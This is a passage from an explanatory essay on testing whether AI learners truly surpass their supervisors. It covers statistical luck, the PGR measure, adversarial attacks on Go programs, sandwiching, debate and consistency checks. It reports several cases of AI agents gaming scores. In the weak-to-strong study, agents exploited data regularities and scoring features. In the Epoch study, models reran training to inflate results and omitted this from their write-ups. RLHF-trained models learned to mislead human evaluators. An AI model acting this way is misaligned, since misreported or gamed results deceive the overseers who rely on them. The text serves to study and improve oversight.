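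Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) show the second kind of luck in *ResearchGym*. They took the code behind five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method and asked an AI agent to invent its own. The agent used GPT-5, which later models have since overtaken, and tried each task three times. In one task, a model had to learn new categories of image without forgetting the old ones. The agent's best attempt reached 80.42% accuracy, but the average was 30.75%, with a standard deviation of 37.39 points. That variation is far too large to come from the choice of test images. Anyone who ran the agent once should have expected a result nearer 31% than 80%. Even the best attempt fell short of the 86.75% achieved by an existing method supplied with the code.

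On another task, explaining a model's predictions about data that change over time, one attempt scored 0.589, beating the human researchers' withheld solution (0.463). The average over three attempts was 0.329, below the best method supplied with the code (0.448). On a second version of the same measure, the agent's best score was 0.525, behind the human solution's 0.602. Averaging the two comparisons puts the agent 7% ahead. The attempt that scored 0.589 was the only one of 15 across the five tasks to beat the best supplied method. It shows that the agent could outperform the researchers on that task, but rarely did.

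Three runs are enough to reveal variation this extreme, but they measure ordinary variation poorly. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three runs. With ten runs, the range narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times. The three repetitions of the plant-watering experiment therefore give only a rough idea of how much its results vary.

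### Choose first, then retest

To rule out luck, the researcher decides how to choose among the runs before seeing any results, for example by the highest score on a set of validation questions. The researcher then tests the chosen run once, on cases that played no part in the choice. If the result is disappointing and the researcher chooses another run, the researcher needs new cases to test it on.

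How much of the best run's gain remains on a retest depends on how much of it came from real differences between runs and how much from test luck. Suppose again that the scores of ten runs have a standard deviation of 3 points around the supervisor's score, and that the best run appears 4.6 points better than the supervisor. If real differences have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and test luck has a standard deviation of 2.4, they combine to give 3, because variances add. Real differences then make up 36% of the variance, so a retest should show a gain of about 1.7 points. If the whole spread were test luck, the expected gain on the retest would be zero.

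Wilson explains that Metaculus chose its bot team in the spring season by ranking the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered. It then compared the top ten with the professionals on a separate set of questions. The top ten may have been partly lucky in the qualifying round, but that luck could not carry over to the comparison.

TasteVal uses the same safeguard in each attempt. The researchers under test saw only their validation scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn judged each attempt by one chosen submission's score on hidden test data. The strongest experts also began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and a research agent that skips this step can mistake luck for progress.

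Retesting the chosen run can support the claim that this learner outperforms its supervisor. The claim that the training method produces such learners needs the average result over all runs, including failures. Brown and colleagues' best-of-three Atari results are weaker evidence for the first claim than a retest would have been, and weaker evidence for the second than an average would have been.

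### When the performance gap is small

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, divides the student's gain over the supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so a small gap magnifies chance errors. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling model 72% and the student 71%, give or take one point. The PGR is 50%, but could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 84% and the student 72%, the same one-point uncertainty gives a PGR between 46% and 54%. A one-point error is realistic, since it is roughly the standard error of a 71% score on 2,000 questions.

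The supervisor's and ceiling model's scores are uncertain too. If the three scores have independent standard errors $\sigma_{\text{sup}}$, $\sigma_{\text{stu}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ceil}}$, the standard error of the PGR is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{gap}}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{stu}}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_{\text{sup}}^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_{\text{ceil}}^2}.$$

If each of the three scores has a standard error of one point and the PGR is 50%, the formula gives the PGR a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a gap of 24 points and 61 for a gap of 2. For the smaller gap, this shows only that the PGR means little, because one-point errors in the scores could make the measured gap zero or negative. Testing all three models on the same questions usually reduces the error, because a hard set lowers all three scores together.

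Averaging PGR over many tasks can make the problem worse. Suppose that on one task the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling model 84, for a PGR of 50%. On another, they score 70, 73 and 71, for a PGR of 300%. The average is 175%, almost entirely because the supervisor and ceiling model are only one point apart on the second task. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives 15/25, or 60%. The median is also less sensitive to such tasks, but publishing all three scores for every task is safest.

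### The minimum a claim should report

The figures in this table describe an imaginary study. A real paper could report the same kinds of figures in a short paragraph, and readers need them to tell whether a modest gain is real or the result of luck or an unfair comparison.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Who the supervisor was | 12 trained annotators, the same people who labelled the training data |
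| Conditions and incentives | Up to ten minutes per question with web search, and a bonus for accuracy. The learner had the same search tool |
| Both scores on the same fresh questions | Supervisor 80%, learner 86%, on 400 questions |
| Disagreements and test | The learner won 36 and lost 12. Sign test, chosen in advance, $p = 0.0007$ |
| All training runs | Ten runs, with an average of 84% and a standard deviation of 2 points |
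| How the researchers chose the run | Highest validation score, before anyone opened the test questions |
| Ceiling, if the study reports PGR | 90% after training on ground truth, for a PGR of 60% |

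## Ruling out narrow gains

A learner can pass every check for luck and still outperform its supervisor only on the kind of case the test contained. A small $p$-value supports the claim only for more questions from the same source, not for questions from another source, in another subject, or picked by someone who wants the learner to fail. D-REX's learner, for instance, got its huge Q\*bert score by exploiting a loophole in the game, and the low-temperature chess models gained mostly in a small share of positions.

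### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a large gain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, but it is unclear how widely it applies. They had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong student on a weak supervisor's labels. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The agents tried to raise the PGR, the share of the possible improvement over the supervisor that the student achieves.

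Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including plain training on the labels and training only on those the supervisor was confident about. The best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed methods, ran experiments, shared their findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After a total of 800 hours and about $18,000, they recovered 97% of the gap.

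The result supports two claims: that the student outperformed its supervisor by almost as much as a student trained on ground truth did, and that the agents outperformed the researchers at finding training methods. The researchers had not trained the agents, so the second claim compares a model with outside experts.

The comparison between agents and researchers was also uneven. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, against the agents' 800. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The experiment is good evidence that agents can raise a given score quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers, even on this problem, because nobody measured what people would have achieved with 800 hours and the same freedom.

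One of the two claims can also be true without the other. Agents may find a method faster than people could, but the method may work only in the setting where they found it.

### Where the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested whether the gains extended to new tasks by applying two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics solutions and computer programs. They could adjust each method's settings but not its design. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker in code than in mathematics.

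Wen and colleagues also tried a method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, while the technical post calls it one of the leading methods, with a PGR of 78% on the original task.

The method corrects the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them. It starts with the student's probabilities for each answer, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on questions of that kind, and combines the two by Bayes's rule. Suppose the supervisor chooses answer A and is right 60% of the time on such questions, while the student gives B a probability of 70%. The weight for A is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the weight for B is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the corrected label gives B a probability of 61%. If the student gives B only 52%, the weights are 0.288 for A and 0.208 for B, and the corrected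 label still favours A, with a probability of 58%.

In the production trial, the student's leanings were too weak to correct the labels usefully. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those leanings too simply, by having the model choose A or B in a single word without reasoning first. The trial also changed both the model and the data at once. The method did not transfer to production unmodified, but the trial provides little evidence about the agents' other methods.

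### Shortcuts that survived the shifted tests

Some agents also gamed the scoring, raising their PGR by exploiting regularities in the data or features of the scoring process without making better use of the supervisor's labels. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

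Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing patterns that gave away the answers and by testing every method partly on shifted data. In programming, for example, the shifted test used harder problems from the same collection. The shortcuts worked there too. A shifted test can expose a method's dependence on something only if the shift changes it, and using harder problems does not remove a regularity that comes from how the dataset was assembled.

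Unlimited scoring had a similar effect to trying many training runs and reporting the best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it turned the test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The results in mathematics and code are better evidence than the headline 97%, because the agents had developed both methods on the chat task and could not have fitted them to the new datasets.

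Anthropic applied several of these lessons in a later study where agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. It withheld some tests from the agents, rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains held in each case. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

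The later study also included a more successful trial at production scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap between that version's score and a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. This measure differs from PGR because its upper limit is a perfect score rather than the score of a model trained on ground truth. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure, and that it did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The 28 safety researchers in the study scored lower than the agents, but Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals.

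### Research without a score to climb

The weak-to-strong agents could test every idea against a single number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that had no such number, each taken from an unpublished conference paper. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data has encountered a distribution shift. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

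They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. However, they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few detectors without success, then argued that no detector of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". When automated reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

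A run with a different model on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so these agents failed differently from the ones that gamed the PGR. The verdicts were not close, but the evidence is thin. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything.

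The missing score cannot be the whole explanation, because a test by the research group Epoch AI included a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to invent a new training technique for language models. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

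Both models overstated their findings. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their best scores, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Both presented useless or already known methods as novel. Newer models that probably knew of SDPO from their training did better but could not match it.

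The two studies held agents to different human standards, which helps explain why agents won in one and lost in the other. The weak-to-strong agents had to beat older methods that had been tuned for a week. Epoch's agents had to match an invention that the testers had picked because it worked. Anyone who claims that agents outperform researchers therefore needs to specify which research the agents outperformed.

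These results also become outdated quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress that is getting harder to measure. But a model that leads on benchmarks may still not do a job well. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

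### Strong Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go has an exact score. The best programs are far stronger than any person in ordinary play, yet they can lose to very weak opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

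KataGo runs a search before each move, and Go programmers measure the size of that search in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The trick worked even when the bot started with a nine-stone advantage, with which a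 human professional would normally be almost certain to win.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version using 32 visits per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three further defences, each against both known attacks and new adversaries trained to beat the defended program.

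| Defence | Result against known attacks | Best new result at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | New adversary won 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few per cent of games | New adversary won 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits | New adversary won 78% |

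The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separate adversary won 81% of games when the program used 512 search visits per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Finding new attacks during those rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. But the adversary that won 42% of its games had used only 26% as much computing as the program it attacked.

Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring trick, which people can easily defend against once they know it. Programs that learned to resist one version did not learn the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause, since playing only against copies of itself does little to make a program explore strategies it would never use. If so, the training that let these programs surpass people without human games also left them with a weakness that people do not share.

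### When the average and the worst case disagree

Whether KataGo is better than a professional depends on who chooses the opponents. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against those who use the ring trick, while a professional wins 60% and 100%. If a fraction $q$ of opponents use the trick, the program wins more often when

$$0.99(1-q)+0.03q \;>\; 0.60(1-q)+q,$$

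which means when $q$ is below about 29%. Before anyone had published the trick, $q$ was close to zero and the program was clearly better. Once opponents who care about winning learn the trick, $q$ can rise quickly.

Average performance is the right measure when the cases do not depend on the learner's weaknesses, as when a program checks patients' X-rays for fractures. Worst-case performance matters more when someone gains from the learner's failure, or when a single failure does more harm than many successes do good.

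The same conflict can arise with questions. The learner that scored 86% against its supervisor's 80% got 3% of questions wrong that the supervisor got right. If someone found those questions and asked only those, the learner would score 0% and the supervisor 100%. Almost any learner that disagrees with its supervisor will get some questions wrong that its supervisor gets right, so a useful claim about the worst case has to include how serious the errors are and how hard they are to find.

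Tseng and colleagues propose three standards for a robust program: it should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a great deal of computing, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by computing for longer. Only the first standard compares the program with people. None of the defended programs met it, although all of them were far stronger than most people in an ordinary game.

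### A ladder of tests

These cases suggest six tests, each aimed at a kind of narrowness that the ones before it can miss.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | The gain came from luck or memorised answers | The learner relies on quirks of the source |
| A new source | The gain depends on how someone built one dataset | The method suits only one subject |
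| A new domain | The method needs an ability the learner has in only one subject | The method suits only small models |
| A larger scale | The gain disappears in bigger models | Rare failures that ordinary cases do not reveal |
| A deliberate search for failures | Someone with a similar budget can easily make the learner fail | Harder-to-find failures, and ordinary losses that the average hides |
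| A breakdown by type of case | Gains on common cases hide losses on others | Losses within types that nobody thought to separate |

Broader claims need more of these tests. Researchers can claim that a program plays better Go than its author without showing that it can also play chess. But if they want to use a training method on a frontier model, they need the test at scale, however good the results on small models are.

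A deliberate search for failures is necessary because random tests often miss rare ones. If a learner fails on a fraction $r$ of cases, a random test of $n$ cases misses every failure with probability $(1-r)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so a learner that answers 400 random questions without a serious failure could still plausibly fail on up to 0.75% of cases. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weakness before their adversary did.

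For the breakdown, let type $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of all cases and let $g_i$ be the learner's gain on it. The overall gain is

$$g=\sum_i w_i g_i.$$

Suppose the learner scores 8 points higher than its supervisor on routine cases, which make up 90% of the test, and 12 points lower on unusual ones. The overall gain is 7.2 − 1.2 = 6 points. If the learner is then used where 40% of cases are unusual, the gain falls to zero, although neither the learner nor the supervisor has changed.

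OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up AI research but still perform unevenly. A single overall figure would be a poor guide for a team that works mostly in areas where the agents are weak.

A breakdown by type also needs enough cases of each type. In a test of 400 questions, the unusual tenth contains only 40. If the learner and supervisor differ in correctness on 20% of unusual questions, the sample-size formula for the sign test gives about 110 as the number of unusual questions needed to reliably detect that the learner scores 12 points lower. Testers who expect unusual cases to matter should collect extra ones and weight the results by how common each type is in the intended job.

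## Testing when the supervisor cannot check the answers

Every test in the last two sections needs correct answers to score against, and sometimes nobody has them. The supervisor's own answers are always available, but scoring against them counts every disagreement as an error, even when the learner is right.

If the supervisor's answers are used as the answer key, the learner with a true score of 86%, compared with its supervisor's 80%, would get 88%, because it disagreed with the supervisor on 12% of questions. The learner that disagreed on a random 12% would also get 88%, although its true score is 72.8%. A learner that answered everything correctly would disagree on 20% and get only 80%, while an exact copy of the supervisor would get 100%.

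When a program can check the answers, as Lean does for proofs, the tester does not need to rely on the supervisor. Otherwise, the tester needs some other evidence about whether the learner or the supervisor is right when they disagree.

### Two worlds that look the same

Collecting more questions without answers does not help. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds that differ only in their correct answers, and in which the same training has opposite effects. Three coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1, describe every case. In both worlds the supervisor labels a case $2u+z+v$. The student can express $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns to answer $2u+z$.

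| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $\tfrac12u+v$ | $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |

The student differs from its supervisor only in leaving out $v$. In the first world, $v$ is the one part of the label that matches the truth exactly, so leaving it out adds error. In the second world, the label has $v$ with the wrong sign, so leaving it out reduces the total error.

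The inputs, the labels and the student's answers are identical in the two worlds. Any procedure that uses only these to decide whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however much data it has. The misfit between student and supervisor can measure the gain when the student can express the truth, but here it is 1 in both worlds.

A gain of 3 does not make the student good, either. Always answering zero would give an error of only 1.25.

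### What a few correct answers add

Let $w$ be the supervisor's answer, $s$ the student's and $t$ the truth. Expanding the squares gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[w^2]-\mathbb{E}[s^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[t\,(w-s)].$$

Anyone can calculate the first two terms from unlabelled cases, and in the example they come to 6 − 5 = 1. Only the last term requires the correct answers. It is −2 times the average product of the correct answer and the difference between the supervisor's answer and the student's. That average is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

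A few correctly labelled cases, which Li and Cai call anchors, are enough to estimate this one number. In the example a single anchor without noise would do, because the product is always positive in the first world and always negative in the second. With noisy labels, the number of anchors needed to get the sign right grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\gamma$ is the distance of the true gain from zero, and $\delta$ is the chance of a wrong verdict that the tester will accept. Halving the gain or doubling the noise quadruples the number. Lowering the accepted chance of error from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400 only doubles it.

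Judging many supervisors or mixtures of supervisors at once can require more anchors. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting every sign right 90% of the time took 175 anchors for 2 unrelated comparisons and 749 for 256. When the comparisons were copies of one another, it took between about 100 and 110 anchors across the same range. Randomly chosen anchors can also miss rare kinds of cases. The theory covers squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data, so these numbers don't show how many anchors a language model would need.

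For yes/no questions, an expert needs to answer only those on which the learner and supervisor disagree. If they disagree on 12% of 400 questions, the expert answers 48. The expert should not know which answer came from the learner.

### Approval without correctness

If no expert is available, a tester might show the supervisor the learner's answer and reasoning and ask whether they are right. But a learner trained to win approval may get better at winning it without improving at the task.

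Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The training rewards imitated human judgment. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's past judgments of this task and the other on people's general chatbot comparisons. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

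Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
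|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They did not put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

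How far this applies to ordinary training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

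Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and the full stories. This time accuracy increased from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply printed with another version of the critique. They argued that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long source. But the paper had not mentioned either feature, and readers had assumed its set-up was standard.

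The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it does not make approval a reliable test of accuracy. The reward model's score rose both when accuracy stayed flat and when accuracy rose by 23 points, so a developer could not have told from a rising score which had happened.

An AI supervisor also tends to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel and colleagues found this bias in all nine language models they tested as judges of other models' answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Such a judge will tend to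 undervalue a learner for disagreeing with it, even when those disagreements make the learner better.

### Sandwiching

If a supervisor cannot tell good answers from bad, researchers can still measure how well a method of supervision works by testing it on questions that experts can mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts use the method to get the best answers they can from the model without expert help. When they are satisfied, the experts mark the answers. If the results are poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. They hope to find a method that works the first time, so that people can use it on questions no expert can mark.

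In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version, using ordinary conversation with a chatbot as the method and existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and a different 100 alone. Some answered specialised exam questions, and others had five minutes to answer questions about a long story.

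| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same people, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot closed 55% of the gap between individuals and experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. Participants learned to ask it for single facts, distrust its long arguments, and restart the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. On the story questions, they asked for quotations they could look up.

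Participants remained too confident. When their combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Someone without an answer key would not have known this. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors would not, although participants' accuracy hardly improved during the experiment. Bowman and colleagues analysed only four people per task, having excluded one from each group who did so well alone that the chatbot had little room to help.

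*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who direct a model to write software they cannot reliably check.

Sandwiching tests a supervision method on questions that experts can answer. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that the method works equally well on harder questions and with more capable models, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. The experiment cannot test whether the method works under this distribution shift. Sandwiching also requires experts who outperform the model, so it cannot be used once the model outperforms all of them.

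### Help from debate and critique

Bowman and colleagues' participants had to cross-examine the chatbot themselves. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model does the cross-examining. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

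Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with consultancy as part of a study with 507 people. The participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, weighting each vote by confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

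These improvements in judgment are real, but the judgments are still too unreliable to establish that an answer is correct. Random guessing would score 50%, and people who start below that partly through unlucky guesses will tend to score higher when they answer again. Confidence was of some use in predicting accuracy. In the pooled results, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of the total.

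AI judges gained less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

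Adding the critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally accurate, and the judge mostly summarised the objection as one more opinion. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the first critique produced no measurable improvement.

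Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on a critic. But a tester needs problems with known answers to find out whether the critic is more accurate than the judge. The rule is also still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings, and they have not tested it on tasks that a program cannot score.

Developers can also use debate to train models, which rewards the debaters for exploiting any weaknesses in the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking with debate than with standard training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy while the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

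*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines what a person would need to trust the outcome of such an exchange. The person checks the model's claim repeatedly, and the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. The checks are not independent if the person misunderstands the subject in the same way each time.

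### Catching contradictions

A supervisor who cannot tell whether any single answer is right may still notice that two answers cannot both be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general test. A tester finds a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their correct answers, then looks for cases where the model $f$ breaks the rule

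$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big).$$

For example, if one question asks whether an event will happen and another asks whether it will not, the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the correct rating. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated its chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then estimated the chance at 0% after that move was played. A novice could see that something was wrong without knowing the best move. With a more powerful version of Leela, a search designed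 to find contradictions found up to nine times more large contradictions than random sampling did.

Language models contradicted themselves more often. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's forecasts missed that total by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of pairs. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 refused bail but approved it when Fluri and colleagues made the suspect's criminal record worse. Both models are long out of date, but the checks work on any model.

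A tester can use a learner's contradictions to refute the claim that it is better than its supervisor, if the supervisor's error rate has a known upper limit. Suppose the tester sorts yes/no questions into separate pairs, and the learner contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 15% of all its answers are wrong. If the supervisor gets no more than 10% of the same questions wrong, the learner cannot be more accurate. Without such a limit, the tester cannot tell from the learner's contradictions which is more accurate, because the supervisor may contradict itself just as often.

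Passing every consistency check does not show that the learner is better than its supervisor. A chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all of Fluri and colleagues' chess checks, and a forecaster who answered 50% to every yes/no question would never break the rule for opposite events, but both would be useless. In Li and Cai's example, each of the two possible truths is free of contradiction, so a consistency check could not show which one was real.

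Passing a consistency check is even weaker evidence if the learner has practised that check. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large violations of the rule for opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the rate of large differences between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The instruction reduced the violations it targeted without making the forecasts more consistent in general.

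### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers that nobody can check today will be easy to check later. A tester can score the learner's and supervisor's forecasts after the event without having to follow the learner's reasoning, as in the contests between professional forecasters and bots.

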